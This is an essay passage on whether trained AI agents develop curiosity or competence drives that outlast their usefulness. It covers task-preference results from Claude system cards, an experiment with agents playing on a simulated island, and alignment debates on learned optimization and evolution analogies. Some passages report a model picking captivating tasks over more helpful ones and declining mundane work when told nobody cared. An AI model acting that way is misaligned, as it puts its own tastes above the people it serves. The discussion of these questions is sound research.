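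*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) describes an agent that normally loses interest in a target once it has satisfied its curiosity about it. When the researchers deliberately removed this step, the agent stayed fixed on the target. The agent's designers therefore had to build the step in, and an engineer who leaves it out may not notice until the agent gets stuck.

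A proper test could adapt an existing proposal. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes to train a language model to follow rules of conduct, then reward it only for finishing tasks and count the exposures needed to reverse the earlier training. To test curiosity in the same way, an experimenter could end the curiosity reward, keep training the agent on a task that needs no exploration, and count the episodes until it explores no more than an agent that never had the reward. An ordinary agent would probably lose the behaviour in time, as the agent without a caregiver did, so the useful measurements are how long that takes and how much task reward the agent gives up meanwhile.

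The comparison agent needs to be chosen carefully. Schulz and Scheuber describe an earlier experiment in which they paired identical small language models. Both models in a pair took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one model's rewards depended on what it did. That model later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. A similar pairing would show whether any leftover exploration came from having been rewarded for learning or just from having been rewarded a lot.

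To tell a habit from a goal, the experimenter could then block the agent's usual routes and open a new one to a room it has never seen. An agent with a habit of patrolling would keep bumping into the closed doors or stay in the corridors it knows. An agent that took the new route, and kept taking it even when this made it do worse at its task, would be looking for something new rather than repeating its rounds.

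## Observations of language models choosing difficulty and play

No public evidence suggests that developers have rewarded large language models for competence as such. The models learn to predict human writing, and further training rewards things like correct solutions and helpful answers. Researchers have begun to record what these models do without an assigned task, and some of the results nonetheless look like a taste for challenge.

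### Choosing between two tasks

The most systematic observations come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and publishes a system card, a long document of test results, with each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, describes 3,600 tasks that a language model had written. Most resembled real requests to Claude, such as coding or analysis. The other 430 covered unusual ground, including harmful requests and invitations to explore any topic the model liked. Researchers showed Mythos Preview two tasks at a time, told it that the choice was entirely its own, and asked it to complete the one it preferred. After 50 rounds of these pairings, they gave every task an Elo rating, a score used in chess that rises with each win.

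Another language model scored the tasks on seven scales. The difficulty scale ran from 0 (a one-word answer) to 10 (research-level work). Tasks that scored high on helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty tended to be chosen over others. The correlation with difficulty was stronger for Mythos Preview than for any earlier model in the comparison. Mythos Preview was also the only one with a statistically significant preference for high-agency tasks, which left more of the decisions to the model.

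Mythos Preview may have chosen difficult tasks because they also tended to be complex (a correlation of 0.83) and novel (0.76). Anthropic interprets the result more modestly, as a preference for substantive tasks over trivial ones rather than a love of difficulty. A follow-up supports that interpretation. Several of the model's favourite tasks involved inventing a language, which seemed odd, so the researchers tested variations. The model liked inventing systems of music, mathematics or ecology just as much, but its interest dropped when the researchers reduced the language task to a simple vocabulary list.

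The researchers also looked at patterns of internal activity that correspond to emotion words. In all four models they examined, preferred tasks were associated with patterns for high arousal, such as "ecstatic" but also "alarmed". The link with pleasant emotions was weak, and in some models slightly negative. Whatever these patterns represent, they don't show that the models chose hard tasks because they enjoyed them.

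### Preferred tasks and helpful tasks

Anthropic wants Claude to be helpful, so a preference for interesting work matters most where it conflicts with useful work. The researchers repeated the test with five other wordings. In one, they casually asked the model only to choose a task, not to do it. In another, they told it that other agents would complete whatever it left. In the other three, they asked for the most enjoyable, the most engaging or the most helpful task. Apart from the ranking by helpfulness, the rankings correlated with one another at between 0.73 and 0.89. The helpfulness ranking correlated with the ranking of the most preferred tasks at only 0.48. Anthropic concludes that the model's preferences diverge from its view of what is most helpful.

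In one pair of tasks, Mythos Preview chose to develop an artwork about an animal's sensory world rather than a low-cost water filter. It acknowledged in writing that the filter was more useful but called the artwork captivating. It often passed over practical tasks, reasoning that good resources for them already existed.

This is the closest any of Anthropic's results comes to showing a drive that outruns its function, because the model chose interesting tasks over helpful ones. But no one actually needed a water filter, and the prompt had told the model to choose whatever it liked. The model might still do the helpful task when someone needs it, just as a person who would rather write a novel than do their accounts may still do the accounts when they are due.

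Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation that tested two unfinished versions of Mythos Preview, found something similar to the accounts example. The model wrote cheerful corporate prose without protest when told to. If it learned that the user did not care whether the work got done, it declined many of these tasks, but not other mundane ones. Its tastes therefore affected what it did only when little depended on the result.

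Eleos also found that, among harmless tasks, the model's reported preferences only weakly predicted its choices. It tended to report a preference for creative and complex tasks, but it did not choose them over concrete and simple ones. This is hard to reconcile with the difficulty result, since Anthropic's standard test also recorded choices and found a leaning towards harder tasks. Eleos used different tests on unfinished versions of the model, and either difference could explain the conflict. Harmful tasks might also explain part of it, because the model avoids them in both its reports and its choices, so including them makes the two agree more than they would among harmless tasks alone. It will remain unclear how far Mythos Preview seeks out difficulty and how far it only reports a preference for it until someone runs both tests on the same version of the model with the same tasks.

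Anthropic saw Mythos Preview keep working for very long stretches at tasks it could not complete, while its internal patterns for frustration and desperation grew stronger. This is weak evidence of competence motivation, because the tasks were assigned and a model rewarded in training for finishing tasks might persist in the same way without any interest in the challenge.

### Later models break the trend

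In April, the link between preference and difficulty appeared to get stronger as models became more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, reported a break in that trend and introduced a better measure. The researchers rewrote each of 50 tasks to be easier or harder while keeping the rest the same, then counted how often the model chose each version over a fixed set of other tasks. The "preference slope" is the average change in this win rate for each extra point of difficulty. It removes much of the confusion between a task's difficulty and other reasons a model might prefer it.

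On this measure, Opus 4.8 preferred easier tasks, as did its predecessor, Opus 4.7, though less strongly. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model preferred harder tasks, with the most positive slope of any model up to that point. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, placed that model between the two. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reported a slight preference for harder tasks. The table also shows results for generativity, the degree to which a task calls for inventing something rather than reproducing existing knowledge.

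| Model, 2026 | Harder or easier tasks | Generativity |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Prefers harder | Preference rises across the whole range |
| Opus 4.8 (May) | Prefers easier, more so than Opus 4.7 | Weakest preference of the models compared |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Prefers harder, marginally more than Mythos Preview | Preference rises across the whole range |
| Opus 5 (July) | No clear preference for the hardest over the easiest | Preference rises across the whole range |
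| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Slightly prefers harder | Preference rises across the whole range |

Capability doesn't explain this pattern. Opus 4.8 is more capable than Opus 4.7, and Mythos 5.1 outperforms Mythos 5 on most tests, but in both pairs the more capable model has a weaker preference for hard tasks. The three Mythos models resemble one another more than they resemble the Opus models released around the same time. This suggests that the cause is something in how Anthropic trained each line, though with so few models this is only a guess.

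In all the models, preference rises with difficulty up to a point and then falls, a pattern the slopes do not show. Even Mythos 5 had a weaker preference for the very hardest tasks. An agent that follows learning progress would produce the same curve, since it avoids both tasks it has mastered and hopeless ones. But a language model that picks a hard task in one of these tests learns nothing lasting from it, because its weights do not change. The curve also does not fit a simple desire to perform well, which should favour the easiest task. It may instead come from training to be helpful, since a model can do little to help with a trivial request and would fail at a hopeless one.

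At least in the later models, the taste for invention is more consistent than the taste for difficulty. Anthropic notes that it is also further from anything the company trains for than, say, the aversion to harm. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was especially drawn to tasks with puzzle-like constraints, such as a history of physics in which Newton never published the *Principia*. Such constraints are the kind of unnecessary obstacle that Suits thought makes an activity a game. However, Opus 5 picked these tasks from a list and did not have to think of them.

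### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) dropped the list and gave a coding assistant running on Claude Opus 4.7 control of a body on a small simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent read its surroundings as text and could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things. Thirteen copies started from the same state and ran for thirty hours each. Every hour, the researchers cleared the conversation and put the objects back, so each agent carried forward only its written notes. The first message was "Begin". Whenever an agent stopped, an automatic message asked it to go on doing whatever it wanted.

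The agents stacked cubes into towers, climbed hills, bowled with the rock and laid out constellations on the ground. Eight got to the top of the Spire, the highest point, which an agent can reach only by building something to stand on. One built what it called a cathedral, placed eight cubes in a circle around it and jumped from cube to cube all the way around without touching the ground. Another never climbed onto anything, but made a different picture out of the cubes in each of twenty-five consecutive sessions, first checking its notes for shapes it had already used.

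A third agent recorded a run of fifty juggling catches, then checked the timings and found that the cube had never been in the air. Unlike players of idle games, who are content to watch a number rise, it cancelled the record and tried again under a stricter rule. This looks like an interest in the skill itself, but one would also expect it from a coding assistant trained to check its own work.

Cloos and colleagues argue that this behaviour has several classical features of play, including self-imposed rules and repetition with variation. They leave open whether the agents enjoyed anything.

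In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 preferred easier tasks, yet on the island it went out of its way to make things harder for itself. Perhaps the model avoids difficulty when a user might receive a bad answer, but not when failure means a dropped cube. Or the two tests may measure different tendencies that look alike. Either way, a single measure of "liking difficulty" isn't a reliable guide to what a model will do with free time.

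The agents also needed more outside help to stay active than a summary of what they did suggests. Cloos and colleagues found that without the hourly resets, an agent became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Even with resets, some agents spent time doing nothing and answered each request to continue with a single dot. Long conversations can make language models work badly for many reasons, so the slowdown doesn't necessarily mean that the agents lost interest, but it is poor evidence for a drive that never stops. The payoff test is also hard to apply. The island had no score or reward, but the agents were asked to continue when they paused, so their activity was not entirely unprompted.

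### What the free time was good for

The researchers then gave the thirteen agents four jobs, with an hour for each, and compared them with thirteen new agents that had never seen the island. The groups differed only in the contents of their notes.

In one job, the agents had to build as many five-block towers as they could with twelve cubes, which are enough for two. Because the experienced agents had learned that throwing the rock hard enough produces extra blocks, eight of the thirteen built more than two towers, compared with two of the thirteen new agents. If experience made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 4 per cent of the time. The experienced agents also put an average of 10.3 objects on top of the Spire, against 3.5 for the new agents, and more of them threw a block onto it from below. They did no better at building the tallest single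 tower.

Cloos and colleagues then erased particular passages from the notes to see what each one contributed. When they removed every mention of the rock trick, one agent's average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other jobs did not change. When another agent lost its note about throwing in mid-jump, it took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the Spire. Six agents had discovered the mid-jump throw during their free time, and the researchers had not known their simulator allowed it.

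This neatly demonstrates White's argument that idle exploration becomes useful when a need arises later. It doesn't show that the agents explored in order to become capable, or that play was a good use of thirty hours. To show that, the researchers would have needed a third group told to practise, or one that moved at random while keeping the same kind of notes.

Some of what the agents learned was false. One wrote in a note that the command for placing blocks could not stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. It built poor towers until the researchers deleted the note. The agent that spent its time on pictures had recorded as verified that jumping was useless for climbing, and advised itself not to waste time trying. It never properly tried again, even in the tests. Its belief that it couldn't leave the ground partly explains why it spent thirty hours drawing, which someone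 who saw only the drawing might have attributed to a passion for art.

### Taking away the curious character

In the main runs, the agents' instructions told them that they were naturally curious, got bored easily and loved exploring and learning new things. An agent that then explores and learns may only be acting out that description.

Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more agents without the description and with much shorter instructions. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This is good evidence that the agents did not need to be told to be curious, though with five runs and a fixed checklist of activities, they could have detected only a fairly large difference.

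The shorter instructions also left some hints in place. The agents still had a notes file with a heading about what they knew and could do, and advice to separate tested facts from hypotheses and record what would confirm or refute each one. This may have encouraged them to run experiments. They also still received the automatic message asking them to continue. A stricter test would use a blank notes file and no such message.

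Five agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, received the full description of the curious character but did much less with it. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, none of the Kimi agents recorded making a pattern on the ground, and just one of the ten recorded reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their notes. In this setting, the description was not enough to produce varied play, and Opus 4.7 played without it. The three models ran inside different coding programs, each with its own standing instructions, so the models themselves may not account for the whole difference.

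### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative to competence motivation is that the agents were imitating human writing. They played basketball, drew Orion and a Christmas tree, and built a stone heart in memory of a ring that one of them had thrown into the sea. They can only have got these ideas from people. Cloos and colleagues reply that memorised examples can't fully explain the behaviour, because the agents had never seen this island and learned things there that improved their later performance. This rules out simple copying, but a model could still be imitating more loosely, by continuing the story of a lively castaway with a box of bricks and filling in the details from what it finds around it. The small model that picked up useless keys may have been drawing on stories and games in a similar way. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 must also have learned from a great deal of human writing,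 yet they played far less, so imitation explains what the agents chose to do better than it explains why some of them did so much.

Character training could explain the difference between companies. Anthropic trains its models towards a written constitution that describes how it wants Claude to behave. Its researchers traced Mythos Preview's frequent remarks about being unsure of its own experience, using a method that estimates which training data most influenced a given output, and often found material about Claude's character. Anthropic also reports that Eleos found the model's behaviour and beliefs about itself close to the constitution's account of Claude's nature, and that the model listed curiosity among the values that make it what it is. If training has already made a model act like a curious character, that would explain why deleting the word "curious" from its instructions changed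 very little.

I find this the most convincing explanation for the island, but it explains the paired tasks less well. Anthropic trained both Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 towards the constitution, yet they came out at opposite ends of the difficulty scale within two weeks of each other.

Training on task success might also contribute to this behaviour. Developers reward models for solving coding and other problems, and a model trained on thousands of them may have acquired the habit of setting a target and working towards it, whether or not anyone supplies one. Some of the agents' projects seem to fit this explanation. One agent tried to reach a height of exactly 30 units, a number with no significance on the island, and another aimed for a "Grand Slam" of one cube on each of the eleven hills. Such a habit would also explain the long persistence at impossible tasks. And because developers have little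 to gain from problems that a model always or never solves, much of the training may involve problems of middling difficulty, which could help to produce the rise and fall in the preference curves. Pursuing targets would then be a means that has become an end, as with the agents that went on collecting keys. But this explanation gives no obvious reason for a model to mourn a lost ring, and GPT-5.5 mostly rested, although it presumably had plenty of the same kind of training.

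These explanations can all be partly true, and they are hard to separate by studying a finished model. Anthropic already interviews versions of its models from different stages of training about their circumstances. If it also gave those versions the paired tasks, or thirty hours on the island, it could see when the taste for difficulty or play appears. A taste already present after the model had learned only from text would suggest imitation, while one that appeared during character training, or grew as the model practised solving problems, would suggest that this later training was responsible.

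None of the explanations needs a reward for competence. The observations therefore show that behaviour resembling competence motivation can appear without such a reward. They cannot show that the reward leaves a lasting drive behind, because as far as anyone outside the companies knows, these models were never given one. If an engineer adds a competence reward and the agent then invents juggling records, the engineer will need to know how much the same agent would have juggled without the reward.

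The observations also provide little evidence about whether models would neglect other work to pursue difficulty or play. The island agents had no other work, and nobody was waiting for results from the models that chose between tasks. A harder test would give an agent a dull chore that someone needs by the end of the hour, keep the cubes available, and check whether the agent finishes the chore.

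## How far the human case carries over to trained agents

No published experiment has switched off an agent's competence reward and measured what skill-seeking remained, so for now the argument relies on an analogy with humans. People go on pursuing skills that no longer help them survive or have children, and whatever made them this way resembles the way engineers train agents. An agent trained for competence will therefore probably go on pursuing a skill after it stops being useful.

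The examples of knitters, mountaineers and chess players only partly support the claim about people. Even if that claim were certain, the argument could still fail, because it isn't obvious what in the human case corresponds to training.

### Two ways to match people with machines

In one possible comparison, which we call the evolution mapping, natural selection corresponds to the trainer, fitness to the reward, and human motives to the goals that a trained agent ends up with.

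The other candidate is the brain's reward system, which makes some experiences feel good and so shapes what a person comes to care about. In this lifetime mapping, the learned goals are particular attachments, such as a love of the piano. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, defends a version of it in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He compares human development to building a program that learns to play Pac-Man. Evolution corresponds to the engineers, the human genome to the code they write, learning within a lifetime to training, and an adult to the trained program.

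| | Evolution mapping | Lifetime mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Natural selection | The brain's reward system |
| What it favours | Surviving offspring | Food, warmth, company and probably growing skill |
| What the learner ends up with | Human drives | Attachments to particular people, places and activities |
| Competence motivation is | A proxy that selection installed | A reward working as built |

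Suppose a woman practises the piano every evening for nobody's benefit, and this does nothing for her reproductive fitness. Under the evolution mapping, she resembles the agent that went on collecting keys. Her drive went along with reproductive success while selection was shaping it, and she still follows it now that it no longer does. An engineer might similarly worry that an agent trained only on an external task will develop a drive to practise that nobody rewarded.

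Under the lifetime mapping, the woman's brain rewards her for improving, and she has learned a good way to improve. If her evenings are a waste, the fault is in the reward and not in what she learned, as with the robot that kept wandering a building its designer had already mapped. She has learned to love the piano, but it is an open question whether she would keep playing if it stopped feeling good.

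The remedies differ too. An engineer with the key-collecting problem needs more varied training, while one with the wandering robot needs a different reward.

The better mapping depends on the agent. An agent with an explicit reward for learning progress fits the lifetime mapping, because someone built in the reward before learning began. A language model rewarded for correct solutions has no known competence reward, so if it seeks out challenges for their own sake, the evolution mapping is closer. Language models could also have acquired something like human competence motivation by learning to continue human writing. In that case, we would learn little from the resemblance about what training for competence does.

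### Evolution as a warning

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the best-known version of the analogy between evolution and training in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They pointed out that training can produce a system with goals of its own, and that these goals may not match what the training selected for. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet hardly anyone aims to spread as many copies of their genes as possible.

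Hubinger and colleagues also noticed a weakness in the comparison. Early humans could not see or infer DNA, so a brain that aimed at genetic fitness would have needed an inborn model of genes. Food and pain are much easier to represent because they come in through the senses. An artificial agent may get far better information about what its designers want than early humans got about fitness.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a starker warning in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think it would have been very hard to predict that humans would like ice cream, sucralose (a sweetener with almost no calories) or sex with contraception. They expect AI development to end in "a machine superintelligence with strange and alien preferences". The essay *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* reproduces the passage.

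There is a good argument that abilities should survive a change of surroundings better than goals do. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that reality "hits back" at false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, but not at a goal that happened to fit the old surroundings. Competence motivation suits this argument unusually well. Someone who wants to master juggling can correct her technique after every dropped ball, but dropping balls gives her no evidence that juggling is pointless. Her drive could survive almost any change of surroundings, with her ability to learn intact.

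Soares argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) that people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value. He also makes a stronger claim, that if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. If even the first claim carries over to trained agents, an engineer considering a competence reward has reason for concern, because an agent that gives some weight to practice may give up some of its real work to practice more. How much it gives up depends on the weight and the environment, as the three-state example showed.

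Falk Lieder wrote in a January 2026 comment on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that the outcomes Yudkowsky and Soares describe were predictable. He has a point about sucralose, because anyone who knew that the tongue detects sweetness rather than calories could have guessed that people would enjoy a calorie-free sweetener. Similarly, anyone who knew that people enjoy getting better at learnable challenges could have guessed that somebody would one day sell such challenges.

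But both guesses require knowing what the drive is, and we can't infer that from the fact that evolution selected for offspring. Like Lieder, an engineer who writes a competence reward has the formula for the drive. If a model trained for correct answers develops a drive to solve puzzles, its engineers can't infer that drive from what they trained for, which is the problem Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

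### Objections to the evolution mapping

Kaj Sotala, who has written about AI risk and psychology, argued in 2023 that natural selection never had one constant target. Selection favoured dark peppered moths when soot covered English cities and light ones when the air got cleaner. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time, but Sotala doesn't think selection was training animals to want it. Humans evolved many desires and still have them. He thinks people play computer games for the same reasons that motivated hunter-gatherers, including the feeling of competence. Engineers can hold their target steady, so Sotala expects trained goals to be more reliable than the comparison with evolution suggests.

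This is a good reason not to call a love of games a new or alien motive. But it doesn't show that the motive still serves its function, because a motive can stop being useful without changing.

Drives also differ in how closely they specify behaviour. People blink in much the same way in any century, but someone who wants to learn or become capable has to work out what to do. The same wish can lead one generation to look for edible roots and another to pursue speed records in *Super Mario*. Knowing that the drive stays constant therefore gives little reassurance about what people will do with it.

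Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected in 2022 that evolution is too unlike machine learning to be much evidence about trained agents. Selection changes genes, which influence a person's values only indirectly, through the brain's learning process and rewards. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, directly adjusts the network itself. Pope gave about 60 per cent of the weight to evidence from how individual people acquire values and about 4 per cent to evidence from evolution, though he said he had not considered these figures very deeply. He later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

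One of his reasons is that the human species evolved once, whereas billions of people have each learned a set of values. That large sample is useful for studying upbringing but less so for studying competence rewards, because nearly all those people have much the same reward system. Nobody can compare them with a population that grew up without any pleasure in improving, but an engineer could quickly make the equivalent comparison with agents.

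Byrnes objects to a different part of the evolution mapping, the assumption that an automatic search designs the whole mind, which then works without further help from the search. He doubts that engineers will build general intelligence that way. Learning algorithms take a lot of computation to run and rest on fairly simple principles, so he expects people to design them directly, as they have with nearly all those in use. People would then also choose the reward.

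*The Evolution Argument Sucks* raises a more basic objection, that evolution has no goals for anyone to act against. It allows that the argument can be restated with fitness as a "loss function", the score that training reduces. The objection does not affect the idea that a drive can outrun its function, since a biological function does not require anyone to intend it.

A machine's function, however, does depend on what people intend. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) uses Aristotle's contrast between an oak, which grows by its own nature, and a bed, which is for sleeping because people make and use it for that. AI systems are like beds in this respect, and they have several layers, so different people can impose different ends on the same system. An agent that never stops improving at chess might be a success for the researcher who trained it and a problem for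 the company that pays for its electricity. Anyone who claims that the agent's drive has outrun its function therefore needs to specify whose purpose defines that function.

### An engineer who goes away for 100,000 years

Byrnes rejects the evolution mapping but keeps much of the warning. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he replaces evolution with Ev, an imaginary demigod who designs humans to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and inborn drives such as an aversion to injury and a taste for sweet food. She checks that the design works in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, then leaves and doesn't check again until 2025.

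One of the drives the designer installed rewards novelty, so that people would explore their surroundings. She returns to find them indoors, exploring video game landscapes. The drive works as she built it, but the result still surprises her. The lifetime mapping therefore doesn't guarantee a good result, because a designer can know every drive in detail and still fail to foresee what those drives will lead learners to do.

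Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have separately argued that human history looks better than this by evolutionary standards. People are not extinct, most still want children, and their descendants might settle other planets. Byrnes answers that Ev is fictional, so we can choose a final goal for her that would leave her either pleased or appalled. He thinks her surprise matters more, since real engineers may be unpleasantly surprised too.

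He also stresses that people created most of their new surroundings themselves. They came up with ideas, kept those that were coherent or worked, and built on them. Unlike a taste for sugar, the desire to get better at things can help produce refineries, chess and game consoles. Competence motivation therefore differs from most other drives in that it helps create the surroundings in which it may stop being useful.

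An artificial agent could repeat this only if it could build on its own discoveries. Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that public models did not do so to any significant degree. Since then, the agents on the island have done so on a small scale, by writing down tested tricks and using them in later sessions.

Pope doubts that machines will repeat the sudden human leap. He argues that for most of evolutionary history, nearly everything an animal learned died with it, and that humans advanced quickly once culture began to preserve that learning. He sees no comparable loss in AI training. *A lens on the sharp left turn* reconciles him with Byrnes by treating Ev's absence, and so how closely anyone supervises the learning, as the important condition. For competence rewards, supervision seems a more useful focus than the speed of the leap, because an unsupervised agent can waste a year on juggling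 without becoming more intelligent.

### Whether the agent wants what its reward measured

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that came before it, and that the agent need not come to want the reward itself. On this view, an agent rewarded for learning progress may not want to make progress. Byrnes gives the example of cocaine, which he does not want even though it would act strongly on his reward system. Pope's example is a button that gives constant bliss and kills a member of one's family. Most people would refuse to press it because of values they have already formed.

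Reward for progress could therefore leave an agent attached to the workshop where it used to progress, or to the routine it followed there. The agent might stay long after it had learned everything it could there. This would still be an excess, but it would look more like attachment to something familiar than a drive to gain more skill.

Turner adds that people cannot come to value something they never think about. This would explain why humans did not evolve a wish for genetic fitness, since early humans had no concept of it. People can think about their own skill, though. A child can notice that she catches more balls than she did last week. Most of the maze agents saw only a picture of the maze and nothing about their past results, so they had little basis for coming to value skill. A language model that keeps notes on its juggling record has more basis for doing so.

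A society may drift towards reward even if its individual members don't chase it. Byrnes observes that ice cream, television and video games all act on inborn drives more directly than what came before them. Many agents that could build tasks for one another might drift the same way if their competence reward stayed active and they spread whichever tasks gave the most reward.

### Competence as a means

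Most useful skills are instrumental goals, and John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) argue that such goals are safer than terminal ones. A baker who cares only about making one chocolate cake doesn't mind if the oven melts once the cake is done. But while he is fetching cocoa, he must not melt the oven or smash the eggs, because he still needs them for the cake. An instrumental goal comes with unstated limits that protect the larger purpose. In a restaurant, where many cooks share that purpose, each cook must also put the eggs back where the others will find them.

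An agent that practises welding only because a job requires it should, on this account, stop when its welds are good enough and leave enough steel for the job. It would pass the sufficiency test without anyone adding a stopping rule.

In Aristotle's terms, something is hypothetically necessary if it is needed to reach a certain end. Fourie uses this idea to argue that some conditions help with so many ends that designers should expect capable systems to seek them, and should manage the tendency instead of hoping to eliminate it. Skill seems to be one of those conditions. But a condition that is necessary only for an end is no longer needed once that end is gone, so hypothetical necessity can explain why an agent practises before a job but not why it would continue afterwards.

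The weak point is the assumption that a trained agent keeps checking whether its means still serve its ends. Wentworth and Lorell's baker does this by definition. The key-collecting agent did not, because its training mazes never rewarded checking. People also sometimes forget why they first wanted money.

Rewarding competence makes the problem worse because it reinforces the means directly. Marklund and colleagues consider the hope that rewarding useful intermediate steps merely leads an agent to do a task as a person would, and they use a three-state example to show that this can be badly wrong. Engineers who add a competence reward to speed up learning may therefore remove the limits that make instrumental competence fairly safe.

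### Differences that matter for competence

A person's reward system works for life, whereas engineers usually stop rewarding an agent when training ends. Byrnes contrasts a person, who needs in the second half of a conversation what they learned in the first, with a model like GPT-3, whose weights stay fixed while it answers. An agent with fixed weights can't grow more attached to practice over the years, or transfer that attachment to a new hobby through further reward. It also can't unlearn a useless habit, whereas the agent without a caregiver unlearned walking once it brought only penalties. A fixed agent is therefore less likely than a person to develop new excesses, but more likely to keep one it already has.

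Some agents might replace the missing reward with their own judgement. Byrnes describes mathematicians who are locked in a building for a month with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics, because they can judge for themselves which ideas make sense. He compares this judgement to an internal loss function. An agent that could judge its own work in a similar way could keep improving by its own standards after its designers stopped scoring it, and would then be closer to the human case.

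In people, interest in a particular object fades as they master it, though nobody has shown that their general appetite for mastery does. Engineers can choose whether an agent's reward fades. If they reward learning progress and the set of skills is limited, overshoot is less likely than in humans, who can always find something new to master. If the supply of new skills is endless, the agent is in much the same position as people. A reward for performing well doesn't fade, so it makes overshoot more likely, and the agent may keep repeating something easy.

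Human practice also costs effort. People get tired, and young animals play less when they are hungry. Suppose the *n*th hour of practice is worth 10/*n* to the learner and every hour costs *c*. The learner should stop when 10/*n* falls below *c*, which happens after 10/*c* hours:

| Cost of an hour (*c*) | Hours of practice before stopping |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 200 |
| 0 | No limit |

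The values are invented, but they show how even a rapidly fading interest can produce unlimited practice if practice has no drawbacks for the agent. An agent has no muscles to tire. Its computing costs the operator money, but the agent doesn't take that into account unless the reward includes it. Because an agent feels no effort, it is more likely than a human to practice more than is useful. The main protection is that practice takes time, which matters if the agent also values something else it could be doing.

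Designers can run an agent in thousands of test situations, examine its internal activity and retrain it, none of which evolution did for humans. An agent's competence drive is therefore less likely to keep outrunning its function. Beren Millidge, as summarised by Byrnes, adds that people can have preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do. For example, someone with no idea how to make a new plague can still firmly oppose making one. Similarly, a designer could teach an agent to stop practising when a job is done, even for skills that nobody has invented yet.

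Byrnes favours testing before release but doubts that it can give high confidence about an agent that keeps learning, just as he can't predict what humanity will do in future from all the human behaviour he has seen. He gives more weight to supervising the agent while it works. The three-state example also gives reason for caution, because a very small change in the reward turned perfect behaviour into complete failure.

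Status is the difference that most weakens the inference from people to trained agents. Climbers and chess players may persist partly because others admire them, and admiration may once have helped people have more children. An ordinary agent in a maze has no rivals or reputation, so it has one less reason to continue past the point of usefulness and is less likely to do so. Some of what looks like a runaway competence drive in adults would therefore be absent even in an agent with an exact copy of that drive.

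Some training methods reintroduce something like status. If people rate a model's answers and prefer impressive work to adequate work, the model learns that adequate work isn't enough. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, always faced an opponent of its own strength, so no level of skill could guarantee a win. Such agents never reached a level of performance that was enough during training, and they might be slow to recognise one in other settings.

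### Predictions that an experiment could refute

These differences lead to predictions that researchers could test with fairly small agents. Imagine a simulated robot that delivers parcels around a building. Deliveries pay well, but each takes a long time. Side rooms contain puzzles that don't help with deliveries, and the robot gets an extra reward for practising them. The experimenter sets this extra reward high enough that, at first, an hour of puzzles pays more than an hour of deliveries. If fading and the supply of new skills matter in the way suggested here, the robot should end up as follows:

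| Reward for practice | Five puzzles in total | Endless new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Fades with mastery | Goes back to deliveries | Keeps moving to new puzzles |
| Does not fade | Repeats a puzzle it has mastered | Repeats a puzzle it has mastered |

The prediction fails if the robot with five puzzles and a fading reward still neglects its parcels, or if the robot with endless puzzles goes back to work. The experimenter should calculate the robot's success rate exactly, because chance variation in measured progress alone could keep it practising.

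The next prediction is that robots with fixed weights should keep visiting the puzzle rooms after the practice reward stops. Robots that continue to learn from deliveries should cut their visits to the level of comparison robots that received just as much reward in training, but never for practice. They should do so sooner if every step carries a penalty. If the learning robots were still solving puzzles after thousands of episodes in which doing so had lowered their reward, the prediction would be wrong, and they would resemble Allport's sailor more closely than the differences between people and machines suggest.

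A third experiment would test Turner's account. During training, the robot makes all its progress on puzzles in blue rooms. The experimenter then freezes its weights and offers a choice between a blue room with a puzzle it has mastered and a red room with a new one it could learn. If an agent can value only what it can represent, a robot that sees only the rooms should choose blue. A robot that also sees a running record of its improvement, both throughout training and in the test, should choose red more often. If the record makes no difference, either Turner's condition is wrong or the robot never learned to use the record. The experimenter could check the second possibility by testing whether the robot's internal activity tracks its rate of improvement.
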